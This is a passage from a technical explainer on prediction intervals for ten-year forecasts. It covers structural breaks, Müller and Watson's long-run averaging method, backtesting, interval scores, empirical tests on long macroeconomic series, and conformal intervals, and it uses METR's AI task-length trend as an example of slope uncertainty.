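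Forecasters can also keep the original model and add its latest error to every future forecast. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that this adjustment, called an intercept correction, can remove the bias from a past shift. For example, if the index is 10 percent above a fitted trend line, the corrected forecast stays 10 percent above the line in every future year. The correction is a mistake if the deviation was temporary, and like differencing, it does not correct for future shifts.

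Hendry also warns against explaining away unusual events. Forecasters often add a term to the model for a past crisis, which removes that year's shock from the residuals. One shock of four standard deviations in 40 years raises the estimate of $\sigma$ by about 18 percent, so removing it makes the interval about 15 percent narrower. Removing the shock is justified only if the forecaster has reason to believe that no such crisis will occur in the next ten years.

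### How the horizon multiplies an error in the slope

The effect of an unstable drift is clearest in a series that grows quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that these systems complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that this length doubles about every seven months. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over ten years, the first figure gives about 17 doublings and the second about 33.

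Forecasts from the two slopes would differ by about 10 percent after one month, by a factor of 3 after one year, and by a factor of about 75,000 after ten years. An error in the starting level would not grow with the horizon. METR pointed out that if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast would be off by that same factor at every horizon, and the date at which AI reaches a given ability would move by only about two years.

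Allowing for parameter uncertainty would not have covered the change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for the original estimate, which excludes 3.6 months (about 110 days). The interval allowed for the choice of tasks and for random variation between runs, but not for a faster trend. METR's estimate also depended on the starting date. With its updated tasks, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, which would imply 19, 28 and 41 doublings in ten years.

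A small error in the slope matters over ten years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the levels by a factor of 2.3. Over ten years, a 10 percent error in a doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to about three doublings, or a factor of 8.

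### Letting future breaks occur as often as past ones

An interval that allows for future shifts needs estimates of how often they happen and how large they are. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) estimate both from past data in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, the working version of an article published in 2006. They divide the history into regimes, each with its own intercept, autoregressive coefficient and error variance. Each month the series either stays in its regime or moves to a new one. The regimes' coefficients come from a common distribution, which the model estimates from all the regimes.

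A forecaster can simulate from this model much as from an ordinary ARIMA model. Each path starts with coefficients drawn for the current regime. Every future month has a small chance of a break, after which the path continues with new coefficients drawn from the common distribution. At short horizons most paths have no break, so the forecast is close to that of the current regime. As the horizon lengthens, more paths include a break, which widens the interval.

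Pesaran and colleagues applied the method to monthly US Treasury bill rates. They estimated the model on data from 1947 to 1997, found six breaks, and forecast each month from January 1998 to December 2002, up to 60 months ahead. At the average rate of six breaks in about 50 years, the chance of at least one break is 45 percent in 60 months and 70 percent in ten years.

Interest rates fell sharply after 2000. The table gives the root mean squared error over the 60 months, in percentage points.

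| Forecasting method | Error |
|---|---|
| Model with future breaks | 1.36 |
| Estimates from the full sample | 2.06 |
| Estimates from the latest five years | 2.00 |
| Estimates that give recent data more weight | 2.04 |

The forecast distributions differed even more than the point forecasts. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell outside the central 90 percent of the no-break model's distribution about two thirds of the time, but never outside the central 90 percent of the distribution that allowed for breaks.

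This is strong evidence that the no-break interval was too narrow, but weak evidence that the interval allowing for breaks had the right width, because all 60 forecasts started in the same month. The gain in point accuracy may also be partly luck. The average coefficients of the common distribution imply a long-run rate of about 3.4 percent, well below the roughly 5 percent at the end of 1997. Allowing for breaks therefore tended to lower the forecast, and rates happened to fall.

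The number of past breaks was also uncertain, so Pesaran and colleagues averaged over models with one to seven breaks. The model with six breaks got 82 percent of the weight and the model with seven got 18 percent, and the averaged forecasts were almost identical to the original ones. Forty annual observations would rarely give such clear results. A series like the invented index might show one break or none, and estimates of how often breaks occur and how big they are would depend largely on the forecaster's prior.

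### Whether the interval becomes too wide to use

Critics object that an interval allowing for every possible break would be too wide to be useful. Chatfield partly agrees, writing that some proposed adjustments make 95% intervals so embarrassingly wide that they do little except show how uncertain the future is.

But a forecaster only needs to allow for breaks of a plausible size and frequency. Suppose the invented index's drift has a 5 percent chance of changing each year, and each new drift comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.03. The table shows the effect on the year-ten interval, which also includes the uncertainty in the estimated drift.

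| Standard deviation of a new drift | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 108 to 169 | 95 to 191 |
| 0.02 | About 105 to 173 | 92 to 197 |
| 0.04 | 102 to 178 | 84 to 217 |

With a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval is only about 10 percent wider on the log scale than without breaks. Even with a standard deviation of 0.04, where a new drift would typically fall between −0.01 and 0.07, a planner could still conclude from the interval that the index is unlikely to halve or triple. The 80% interval widens less than the 95% interval because most paths have no break, and the few with large breaks mostly affect the extremes.

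That is a good reason to prefer 80% or 90% intervals at long horizons. Clive Granger suggested 50% intervals, which are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. Chatfield thinks a range that the outcome will miss half the time is undesirable, and recommends 90% or perhaps 80%. He would still use the standard formula in most cases, as long as the forecaster states that the formula assumes the future will be like the past.

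Stating the assumption is enough for readers who can judge whether it holds, but most readers of a ten-year forecast cannot. Showing them the interval with and without breaks lets them see how much it depends on the assumption. For the invented index, the two intervals are similar enough that either could support a plan. For a series like METR's, where plausible slopes differ by a factor of two, a ten-year interval that reflected this uncertainty would be too wide to plan with, and a forecaster would do better to shorten the horizon than to narrow the interval.

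## Forecasting the ten-year average with long-horizon methods

A forecaster who has to keep the ten-year horizon can forecast average growth over the decade instead of growth in its last year. Many decisions depend on the average. The payoffs of some inflation derivatives, for example, depend on average inflation over the next ten years. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed a method for forecasting such averages that does not require choosing a single order of differencing.

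### Average growth and the final level

Let $x_t$ be the yearly change in the logarithm of the index, and $\bar{x}$ the average of the next $h$ changes. Then

$$y_{n+h} = y_n + h\,\bar{x}.$$

The log level at the end of the horizon is the last observed log level plus $h$ times average growth. To turn an interval for average growth into one for the index, the forecaster multiplies its endpoints by $h$, adds the last observed log level and exponentiates the results. The conversion leaves the coverage unchanged.

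Their widths behave very differently, however. Dividing the random walk's forecast variance, with an estimated drift, by $h^2$ gives the variance for average growth:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{h}+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the horizon grows because good and bad years cancel. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which a longer horizon does not reduce. The table shows 95% intervals for the invented index.

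| Horizon (years) | Average growth (% a year) | Index at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.9 to 12.9 | 93 to 114 |
| 10 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 95 to 191 |
| 20 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 107 to 312 |
| 40 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 138 to 798 |

The interval for average growth is less than a quarter as wide at 40 years as at one year. But the top of the interval for the index is 1.2 times the bottom at one year and almost six times the bottom at 40 years. A reader who sees only the growth column could conclude that the distant future is easier to forecast than next year.

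The interval for average growth narrows only if growth has a stable mean. If growth follows a random walk, which means $d=2$ for the level, the variance of the average is $(h+1)(2h+1)/(6h)$ times the variance of one innovation, which rises with the horizon. With fractional differencing, the interval narrows if the order of differencing for the growth rate (one less than the order for the level) is below 0.5 and widens if it is above 0.5. A forecaster who targets average growth therefore still has to know how persistent growth is.

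### Keeping only the slow movements

Müller and Watson start by reducing the growth series to 13 numbers: its mean and 12 weighted averages, whose weights follow cosine waves. With $T$ observations, the average for wave $j$ is

$$X_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{j\pi(t-\tfrac12)}{T}\right)x_t.$$

The weights for $j=1$ are positive in the first half of the sample and negative in the second, so $X_1$ compares early growth with late growth. $X_2$ compares the two ends of the sample with the middle. Wave $j$ takes $2T/j$ periods to complete a cycle, so with 68 years of data the twelfth wave takes about 11 years. The method discards all faster movements, including most of the ordinary business cycle.

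An ARIMA model does nearly the opposite. Its coefficients mostly reflect how one quarter or year relates to the next, and the psi weights extend that relationship to year ten. For the same reason, Mueller and Watson (2013) object to fitting a single fractional model to all the data in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, an earlier version of the paper, since one value of $d$ would have to describe both the quarterly and the decade-long movements.

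In their calculations, using 24 waves instead of 12 would shorten the intervals by about 8 percent on average, but the forecaster would have to assume that the same pattern of persistence also holds for faster cycles. For average growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) per head over 25 years, the 67% interval is 0.6 to 2.3 percent with 6 waves, 1.3 to 2.6 with 12 and 1.5 to 2.6 with 24.

### From 13 numbers to an interval

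The 13 numbers and the future growth rate being forecast are all averages of many observations, so by the central limit theorem they are approximately jointly normal, even if growth in a single year is not. For any given degree of persistence, their covariances are known up to a common scale. The future average then has a Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom.

When growth has a stable mean, the interval has a simple form:

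$$\bar{x}_{\text{past}} \pm t_{12}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}+\frac{1}{h}}, \qquad s^2=\frac{T}{12}\left(X_1^2+\dots+X_{12}^2\right).$$

This is the earlier formula with $s$, the long-run standard deviation, in place of $\sigma$. Because $s$ comes from slow movements, it allows for the tendency of good years to follow good years. The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because 12 numbers give only a rough estimate of $s$. For the invented index, seven waves are enough to cover cycles longer than 11 years, and the 95% multiplier is 2.36. If $s$ is 0.05, the interval for year ten is 89 to 205, compared with 95 to 191 from the drift formula.

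To allow for other degrees of persistence, Müller and Watson describe how much of the variation in growth comes from cycles of each length. Writing $\omega$ for the frequency of a cycle, so that small values of $\omega$ mean long cycles, they use

$$S(\omega)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{1}{\omega^2+c^2}\right)^{d}+b^2.$$

Here $d$ is the order of fractional differencing for growth, $c$ sets how strongly growth returns to its mean, and $b$ sets the amount of ordinary noise around the slow movements. The value of $d$ ranges from −0.4 to 1. When $d$ is −0.4, later years partly reverse a shock to the level. When $d$ is 1 and $b$ and $c$ are both zero, growth is a random walk.

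With sixty-eight years of data, values of $d$ from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit growth in US GDP per head reasonably well. The best value for consumer price inflation is 0.65, so inflation is much more persistent than GDP growth.

Müller and Watson average over the possible values of $d$ to get a Bayesian interval. They give every $d$ between −0.4 and 1 equal prior weight, set $b$ and $c$ to zero, and update the weights using the 12 averages. The interval's coverage is correct on average over the prior, but it can be too low for particular degrees of persistence. At a horizon half as long as the sample, a nominal 90% interval covers 81% of outcomes in the worst case, and a nominal 67% interval covers 54%.

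Müller and Watson therefore enlarge the Bayesian interval until its coverage is at least the nominal level for every combination of $b$, $c$ and $d$. Many enlarged intervals would meet that condition, so they look for the one with the shortest average length. They search numerically for the least favourable distribution, the mixture of parameter values that makes coverage hardest to achieve, and build the interval to have nominal coverage for that mixture. The result is called the robust interval below.

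The hardest cases combine a lot of ordinary noise with a mean that wanders slowly, because the noise hides the wandering. Suppose the invented index's drift changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. The correlation between successive changes in the index would be about 0.06, far too small to detect in 40 observations. But a forecaster who knew the drift was wandering, and still estimated its current value at 0.03, would give an interval of about 84 to 217 for year ten instead of 95 to 191.

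*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) found some of these models reasonably well calibrated at ten years. It labels three variants MW0, MW1 and MWd. MW0 assumes that growth has a stable mean and uses the simple formula above. MW1 assumes that the series being averaged behaves like a random walk. MWd averages over eight values of $d$ from −0.4 to 1, as in the Bayesian interval, but leaves out the final enlargement.

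### US growth and inflation

Müller and Watson applied the method to quarterly US data from 1947 to 2014. The table gives 67% intervals for average growth, in percent per year. These intervals should miss about one outcome in three. They are Bayesian except in the last column, which gives the robust interval.

| Series | 10 years | 25 years | 75 years | 75 years, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
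| Total factor productivity | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Population | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 1.5 |
| Consumer prices | 0.4 to 4.5 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.1 to 5.3 | −0.1 to 5.3 |

The Bayesian interval for GDP per head narrows by about half as the horizon lengthens from 10 to 75 years, as the formula for a stable mean predicts. The intervals for population and prices widen because growth in both is persistent.

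For GDP per head, the ten-year interval implies that income would be 12 to 35 percent higher at the end of the decade than at the start. At 75 years, income would be between 3.1 and 6.0 times its starting level. The interval for average growth is half as wide at 75 years as at ten, but the top of the income range is about twice the bottom, compared with 1.2 times at ten years. The lower end of the robust 75-year interval is only 1.5 times the starting level, because that interval allows for the slow growth after 2007 to persist. For consumer prices, the ten-year interval corresponds to a rise of 4 to 57 percent. The 75-year interval runs from 1.08 to about 53 times the starting level, which would be too wide to be of much use for setting a pension in dollars.

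If the model had assumed a stable mean, its 67% interval for inflation over 25 years would have been 2.3 to 4.8 percent instead of 0.3 to 4.8 percent. The narrower interval is centred on the average since 1947, which includes the high inflation of the 1970s. Allowing for persistence lowers the forecast because inflation was low at the end of the sample.

The inflation intervals may look too wide, especially the 90% interval for ten years, which runs from −1.2 to 6.0 percent. Müller and Watson point to Japan, where ten-year average inflation was below zero from 2003 to 2013. They also compare their forecast with the prices of inflation derivatives in 2011, which implied a probability of about 15 percent that US inflation would average below zero over ten years and 30 percent that it would average above 4 percent. The Bayesian forecast gives 11 and 28 percent. The comparison is loose because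 derivative prices also include any premium investors pay to insure against those outcomes.

### Tests on daily data

A 68-year history contains too few separate decades to test a ten-year interval, so Müller and Watson used daily financial data. Each forecast used 260 trading days, about a year, to predict the average over the next 130. The sample has close to as many observations as their quarterly series, and the horizon is again long relative to the sample. They moved this window forward one day at a time through stock returns from 1926 to 2014 and the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1954 to 2014. The table shows the share of outcomes inside nominal 67% intervals.

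| Series | Stable mean assumed | Bayesian | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Squared stock returns | 42% | 64% | 69% |
| Treasury bill rate | 11% | 53% | 65% |

All three methods work for stock returns, which are nearly unrelated from day to day. Interest rates wander, so last year's average is a poor guide to the next half-year, and intervals that assume a stable mean miss the outcome almost nine times in ten. The enlargement step accounts for 12 percentage points of the gain on Treasury bills. At the 90% level, the robust interval covered 85 percent of outcomes and the stable-mean interval covered 24 percent.

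The forecasts overlap heavily, and the Treasury bill data contain only 115 separate half-years, so the standard error of a coverage figure is about 4 percentage points. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* repeated the test with 116 non-overlapping half-years and found that the robust 67% interval had only 56% coverage. The Bayesian interval had the same coverage, so the enlargement step did not change coverage in that test. The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams carried out that step.

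Neither test shows how well the method forecasts a decade of economic growth. The closest evidence in the 2016 paper comes from simulations of 65 years of data with a horizon half as long. Müller and Watson included sudden changes in the average or the volatility, with sizes typical of the post-war United States. The robust 67% intervals covered 65 to 74 percent of outcomes. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell as low as 79 percent when breaks affected the volatility of a wandering mean. In data simulated from the model of repeated breaks that Pesaran and colleagues fitted to Treasury bill rates, the robust 67% and 90% intervals covered 68 and 85 percent of outcomes, respectively.

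### A forecast made in 1946

A large change in volatility causes more trouble. Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster in 1946 who had annual US GDP per head from 1901 onwards and wanted average growth over the next 46 years. Growth had averaged 1.86 percent, with a long-run standard deviation of 8.54 percent because the period included the Great Depression and two world wars. The stable-mean formula gives a 67% interval of

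$$1.86 \pm 1.01\times 8.54\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{46}+\frac{1}{46}},$$

or 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. Average growth from 1947 to 1992 turned out to be 2.1 percent, close to the centre.

In levels, the interval for income in 1992 ran from 1.05 to 5.5 times its 1946 value. The actual figure was about 2.6 times. If the forecaster had known the post-war long-run standard deviation of 2.6 percent, the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent growth a year, or 1.8 to 3.0 times the 1946 value.

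Müller and Watson call the original interval implausibly wide given what followed, but less so given what people knew in 1946, when many forecasters expected growth to return to the pattern of the 1930s. A single outcome near the centre is not enough to establish which width was right, but the exercise shows that the width depends heavily on past volatility. An interval that is too narrow would be more dangerous. If 46 calm years with a long-run standard deviation of 2.6 percent were followed by 46 turbulent years with one of 8.54 percent, a nominal 67% interval would contain average growth only about a third of the time.

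### The Congressional Budget Office's interval

The US Congressional Budget Office forecasts growth 75 years ahead to judge whether the Social Security pension system can pay its benefits. It describes its approach to uncertainty in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Analysis of Long-Term Social Security Projections* (2005). Müller and Watson's Bayesian 80% interval for growth in GDP per head over 75 years is 1.3 to 2.5 percent a year, roughly the same as the Office's.

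Müller and Watson argue that the agreement comes from two errors in the Office's interval that cancel each other. The Office simulated inputs such as productivity growth using fixed estimates of their average and variability. Ignoring the uncertainty in those estimates makes the interval too narrow. With 68 years of data, the uncertainty in average growth alone widens a 75-year interval like the Office's by about 45 percent, compared with 7 percent for a ten-year one.

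The Office also assumed that shocks to growth do not affect later growth, so that a shock to the level is permanent. In the post-war data, GDP per head appears to return partly to its earlier path, which corresponds to a negative $d$ for growth. Ignoring this partial return makes the interval too wide.

The match gives little support to the Office's approach, because the errors need not cancel for other series or horizons. The match is also only as convincing as the evidence for a negative $d$. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* used a simpler method that treated US growth as persistent, with $d=0.5$. Its 67% interval for average growth over ten years was −0.9 to 4.7 percent, nearly three times as wide as Müller and Watson's 1.1 to 3.0.

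### Costs and limits

The same paper lists practical drawbacks. The forecaster still has to choose the number of waves, the persistence values to consider and the prior. The calculations are slow, and no software package included the method when the paper appeared in 2019. Müller and Watson published MATLAB files with some steps precomputed for 12 waves and for horizons between 0.075 and 1.5 times the sample length. That range includes a ten-year forecast from 40 years of data, where the horizon is 0.25 times the sample length.

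Guaranteeing coverage can also make the interval wider than it needs to be. When yearly growth is unrelated from year to year, the robust 67% interval covers about 74 percent of outcomes. The interval is probably also too wide for a series that always returns to a fixed trend line, because the growth rate would then have $d=-1$, well below the range that Müller and Watson allow. A forecaster with good evidence for such a trend would lose precision by using their method.

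Müller and Watson acknowledge that a future break of arbitrary size can make any forecast fail, and that they did not design the intervals for shifts in volatility as large as the one after 1946. For such shifts, they suggest modelling the path of volatility explicitly. They also treat one series at a time, so the intervals for productivity and population do not show how likely both are to be low together, which matters for a pension system.

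## Testing ten-year intervals against what happened

Müller and Watson's intervals and all ARIMA intervals have the stated coverage only if their assumptions hold. A forecaster can check those assumptions with a backtest, making the forecast the model would have given at each of many earlier dates and counting how often the interval contained the outcome. A backtest captures all sources of forecast error at once, including wrong models and changes in the trend.

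### Running a backtest

1. Choose a starting date and fit the model to the data up to that date only.
2. Compute the interval for ten years later.
3. Move the date forward by a year, fit the model again and make the next forecast.
4. Stop when the ten-year outcome would lie beyond the end of the data, and divide the number of outcomes inside their intervals by the number of forecasts.

At each date the forecaster can fit the model to all the earlier data or only to a fixed number of recent years. The forecaster should also choose the model again at each date, using only the earlier data. Someone who picks the order of differencing from the whole series and then forecasts from 1990 has used data from after 1990, so the backtest will look better than it should.

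The backtest gives $T+1-R-h$ forecasts, where $T$ is the number of observations, $R$ is the number in the first fit, and $h$ is the horizon. The invented index has 40 yearly changes, so a first fit to 20 of them gives 11 ten-year forecasts.

### Why overlapping forecasts hold little evidence

Those 11 forecasts provide much less evidence than 11 non-overlapping ones would, because their outcomes all fall within the last 20 years, which contain only two non-overlapping decades. In a random walk, the errors of two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten innovations, so their correlation is 0.9. One very bad year affects ten forecasts in a row, so misses come in runs.

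Even 150 years of data provide few independent tests. Lunsford and West use 48 years for the first fit, which leaves 93 ten-year forecasts for a typical series, but at most 10 of these do not overlap. The maximum falls to 4 for 25-year forecasts and 2 for 50-year forecasts.

With ten independent forecasts, the estimated coverage of a 68% interval has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.68\times0.32/10}$, or about 15 percentage points, so a good model could easily get 55 or 80 percent on a single series.

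A 95% interval is harder to check than a 68% interval because it misses so rarely. A correct 95% interval has about a 60 percent chance of containing all ten outcomes, and one twice the correct width will almost always contain all ten, so we cannot tell them apart from a perfect record. A correct 68% interval has only a 2 percent chance of containing all ten, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that it was too wide. Intervals that are much too narrow are easy to detect at either level, since a 95% interval of half the correct width misses about three times in ten. Lunsford and West use 68% intervals because they would need longer samples to observe the tails.

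### The interval score

Coverage alone can reward bad forecasts. An interval from zero to infinity has perfect coverage and no use, and a forecaster could get exactly 95% coverage by giving that interval 19 times out of 20 and an absurdly narrow one the other time. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

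$$S = (u-\ell) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(\ell-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 minus the nominal coverage. Lower scores are better. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to the size of any miss. According to R-bloggers' *How confident are you* (2019), the M4 forecasting competition popularised an average of this score over several horizons. The penalty multiplier is 40 for a 95% interval and 6.25 for a 68% interval.

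Take two 95% intervals for the invented index in year ten, both centred on 135. The random walk's interval of 99 to 184 has a width of 0.62 in logarithms. A second forecaster, who believes in a fixed trend line, gives 122 to 150, with a width of 0.21. The index ends at 158, which is inside the first interval and 0.05 above the top of the second. The scores are

$$0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.21 + 40\times0.05 = 2.21.$$

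The wide interval scores much better. If the index had ended at 135, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 0.21 against 0.62. An outcome just over 1 percent outside the narrow interval cancels that advantage.

The average score over many outcomes is therefore much better evidence of which forecaster was right than a single outcome. If the index really follows the random walk, the wide interval scores 0.74 on average and the narrow one 2.13. If the narrow interval has the correct width, the wide one averages 0.62 and the narrow one 0.25. In general, the expected score is lowest for an interval whose ends are the true percentiles of the outcome, so a forecaster cannot improve their expected score by deliberately giving an interval that is too wide or too narrow.

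### A test on 136 long series

The most thorough test of ten-year intervals for economic series is by Lunsford and West, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026. It uses 136 annual series covering ten variables, each in 7 to 18 countries. Most of the series run from the 1870s to 2020. For most series, the first forecast is for the average over 1919–1928 and the last is for the average over 2011–2020.

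Lunsford and West divide the variables into 92 plausibly stationary series and 44 persistent ones. The first group contains stock returns and growth in output per head, labour productivity, consumer prices, the money supply and population. The second contains short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates, and investment as a share of output. Typical autoregressive coefficients range from 0.10 for productivity growth to 1.00 for long-term interest rates.

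The test covers six models. The independent-draws model treats each year's value as a fresh draw around a fixed mean. The AR(1) model has one autoregressive term, whose estimate is corrected for downward bias, and becomes a random walk if that estimate reaches 1. The third is a random walk without drift. The other three are Müller and Watson's MW0 (stable mean), MW1 (random walk) and MWd (unknown persistence).

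The table shows results for nominal 68% intervals at ten years. Each figure is a median across series. Widths and scores are relative to those of the independent-draws model.

| Model | Coverage, stationary | Width | Score | Coverage, persistent | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MW0 | 64% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 35% | 2.30 | 0.82 |
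| AR(1) | 70% | 1.42 | 0.99 | 55% | 2.18 | 0.54 |
| MWd | 73% | 1.56 | 0.98 | 56% | 2.38 | 0.57 |
| Random walk | 95% | 6.64 | 3.15 | 70% | 2.91 | 0.52 |
| MW1 | 77% | 2.73 | 1.63 | 63% | 2.49 | 0.56 |

No model did well on both persistent and stationary series. The random walk had about the right coverage on persistent series, but on stationary ones its intervals were more than six times as wide as those of the independent-draws model. The AR(1) intervals were accurate on stationary series but too narrow on persistent ones. MWd, which does not require the forecaster to choose the persistence, had almost the same weakness as the AR(1).

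On stationary series, the independent-draws model's 68% intervals covered only half the outcomes but scored almost as well as the AR(1)'s, because they were about 30 percent narrower and the penalty for each miss is low at the 68% level. At the 95% level, where the penalty is more than six times as large, the model would probably have scored worse. On persistent series, the random walk had the lowest (best) score in 48 percent of the samples, compared with 28 percent for the AR(1).

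Coverage changes at longer horizons.

| Model | Stationary, 25 years | Stationary, 50 years | Persistent, 25 years | Persistent, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 42% | 27% | 9% | 4% |
| MW0 | 58% | 49% | 22% | 12% |
| AR(1) | 66% | 54% | 40% | 31% |
| MWd | 67% | 58% | 39% | 33% |
| Random walk | 98% | 100% | 72% | 78% |
| MW1 | 86% | 92% | 61% | 64% |

Lunsford and West conclude that the AR(1) and MWd are reasonably well calibrated out to 25 years for stationary series, as is the random walk for persistent ones. They found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. MW1's 64 percent on persistent series at that horizon looks good, but the middle half of its results ranged from 36 to 83 percent. Each series has only two separate 50-year periods, so results would scatter widely even for a correct model, but scatter alone would not explain why the AR(1)'s median on stationary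 series fell from 70 to 54 percent.

The 136 series are also not independent tests, because the same wars, depressions and inflations affected most of the countries. Taking medians removes much of the effect of chance events in individual series, but not the effect of the century's shared shocks.

An earlier version of the study compared the models' intervals with the US Social Security Administration's projections. Lunsford and West found that the best models' intervals were very similar to the agency's range for output and productivity growth, but wider for consumer prices and long-term interest rates.

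### What the results mean for the level of a series

In this test, the independent-draws model for growth rates corresponds to the invented index's ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift, because adding up independent draws of growth around a fixed mean gives a random walk with drift in the log level. An AR(1) for growth corresponds to an ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant for the log level, and a random walk for growth corresponds to an ARIMA(0,2,0).

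The test evaluates forecasts of ten-year averages, not of the value in year ten. For growth rates, the results also apply to the final level, because an interval for average growth keeps its coverage when converted into one for that level. For interest rates, the results apply only to the average.

Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) gives the results for each variable. The table shows the coverage of nominal 68% ten-year intervals, with the models renamed as models of the level.

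| Series | Typical coefficient of growth | Random walk with drift | ARIMA(1,1,0) with constant | ARIMA(0,2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head | 0.24 | 65% | 70% | 96% |
| Labour productivity | 0.10 | 56% | 63% | 97% |
| Consumer prices | 0.62 | 48% | 79% | 95% |
| Money supply | 0.64 | 41% | 66% | 94% |
| Population | 0.81 | 28% | 70% | 88% |

The random walk's interval is about right if the invented index measures something like output per head, but probably much too narrow if it is a price index. With normal errors, 48 percent coverage means outcomes varied about one and a half times as much as the model assumed. These intervals already allow for an estimated drift, so the shortfall has other causes, mainly the tendency of high-inflation years to follow one another. Adding one autoregressive term for growth corrects most of the shortfall.

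The random walk with drift also had nearly the right coverage for output per head at 25 years (70 percent), but its coverage was only 43 percent at 50 years. Its intervals are most reliable when growth has little memory, but even then they are not reliable at every horizon.

### Tests of 95% and 90% intervals

Tests at higher nominal levels mostly come from shorter horizons. In the R-bloggers post, Rob Hyndman cites coverage of 71 to 87 percent for nominal 95% intervals. Those figures come from *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2002), in which Hyndman, Koehler, Snyder and Grose fitted exponential smoothing models to series from two forecasting competitions and measured coverage on held-back data. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have needed to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

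The competition series ran at most 18 steps past the fitting data, or a year and a half for monthly data. The result shows that model-based intervals are too narrow even over short periods, but it doesn't show how much too narrow they are at ten years, when errors in the drift and changes in the trend have had longer to build up.

The evidence for output is more encouraging. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, argue that simple trend curves are likely to dominate long-run forecasts, although breaks at unknown dates will eventually make the forecasts unsatisfactory. Lunsford and West report that Granger and Jeon forecast the logarithm of gross domestic product (GDP) 10 and 15 years ahead with a random walk with drift, and judged from graphs that the actual value almost always fell inside the 90% interval. This agrees with the 65% coverage of 68% intervals for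 output per head, but the model does best on series like output.

### Building intervals from past forecast errors

A forecaster who has run a backtest can also use its errors to make the next interval. The simplest method adds the middle 95 percent of past ten-year errors to the new point forecast. Lee and Scholtes explain in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (2013) why this can work even with a wrong model. Unlike a formula based on the model, it adjusts the interval for the model's faults. If the model's forecasts are usually too low, the past errors are mostly positive and the interval moves up. If its coefficients are poor, the past errors are large and the interval widens.

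Such intervals provably reach the correct average coverage eventually for any point forecasting model, provided the data are stationary and every forecast uses a window of the same length. A trending series therefore needs differencing first. The intervals are correct only on average over time, so they are no wider in turbulent periods than in calm ones.

The amount of data limits the method at ten years. With $n$ observations, a fitting window of $w$ and a horizon of $h$, the method gives $n-h-w+1$ errors. The invented index has 41 observations and a window of 21, so it gives 11 errors from two separate decades. Lee and Scholtes found the intervals fairly reliable up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations, which for annual data means more than 120 years.

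The backtest errors also come from models fitted to less data than the final forecast uses. The ten-year error variance is $15\sigma^2$ with a drift estimated from 20 changes, compared with $12.5\sigma^2$ for 40 changes. This alone would make an interval based on the backtest errors about 10 percent too wide, though with two decades of evidence, chance variation in those decades affects the width far more.

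A related method, which builds intervals for long-run averages from the percentiles of past overlapping averages, has a similar problem. In simulations, *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* found that the method's intervals became too narrow as the horizon grew, and that coverage fell to about half the nominal level in series with long memory. Resampling and smoothing the percentiles raised coverage by about 20 percentage points, but it sometimes remained too low.

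### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction is a version of the same idea with a coverage guarantee for small samples. The forecaster sets some data aside, records the model's absolute errors on them, and uses a high percentile of those errors as the half-width. The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. With $k$ exchangeable errors, an interval whose half-width is the largest error contains the next outcome at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 errors, and a 68% interval needs at least three. For ten-year forecasts, 19 non-overlapping errors take up 190 years.

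*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that errors from a single time series are not exchangeable. The method it describes for several horizons keeps the data in order and takes a separate percentile of the errors at each horizon, but loses the formal coverage guarantee. Online methods instead guarantee long-run coverage. They widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a hit, so the share of hits approaches the target over many forecasts.

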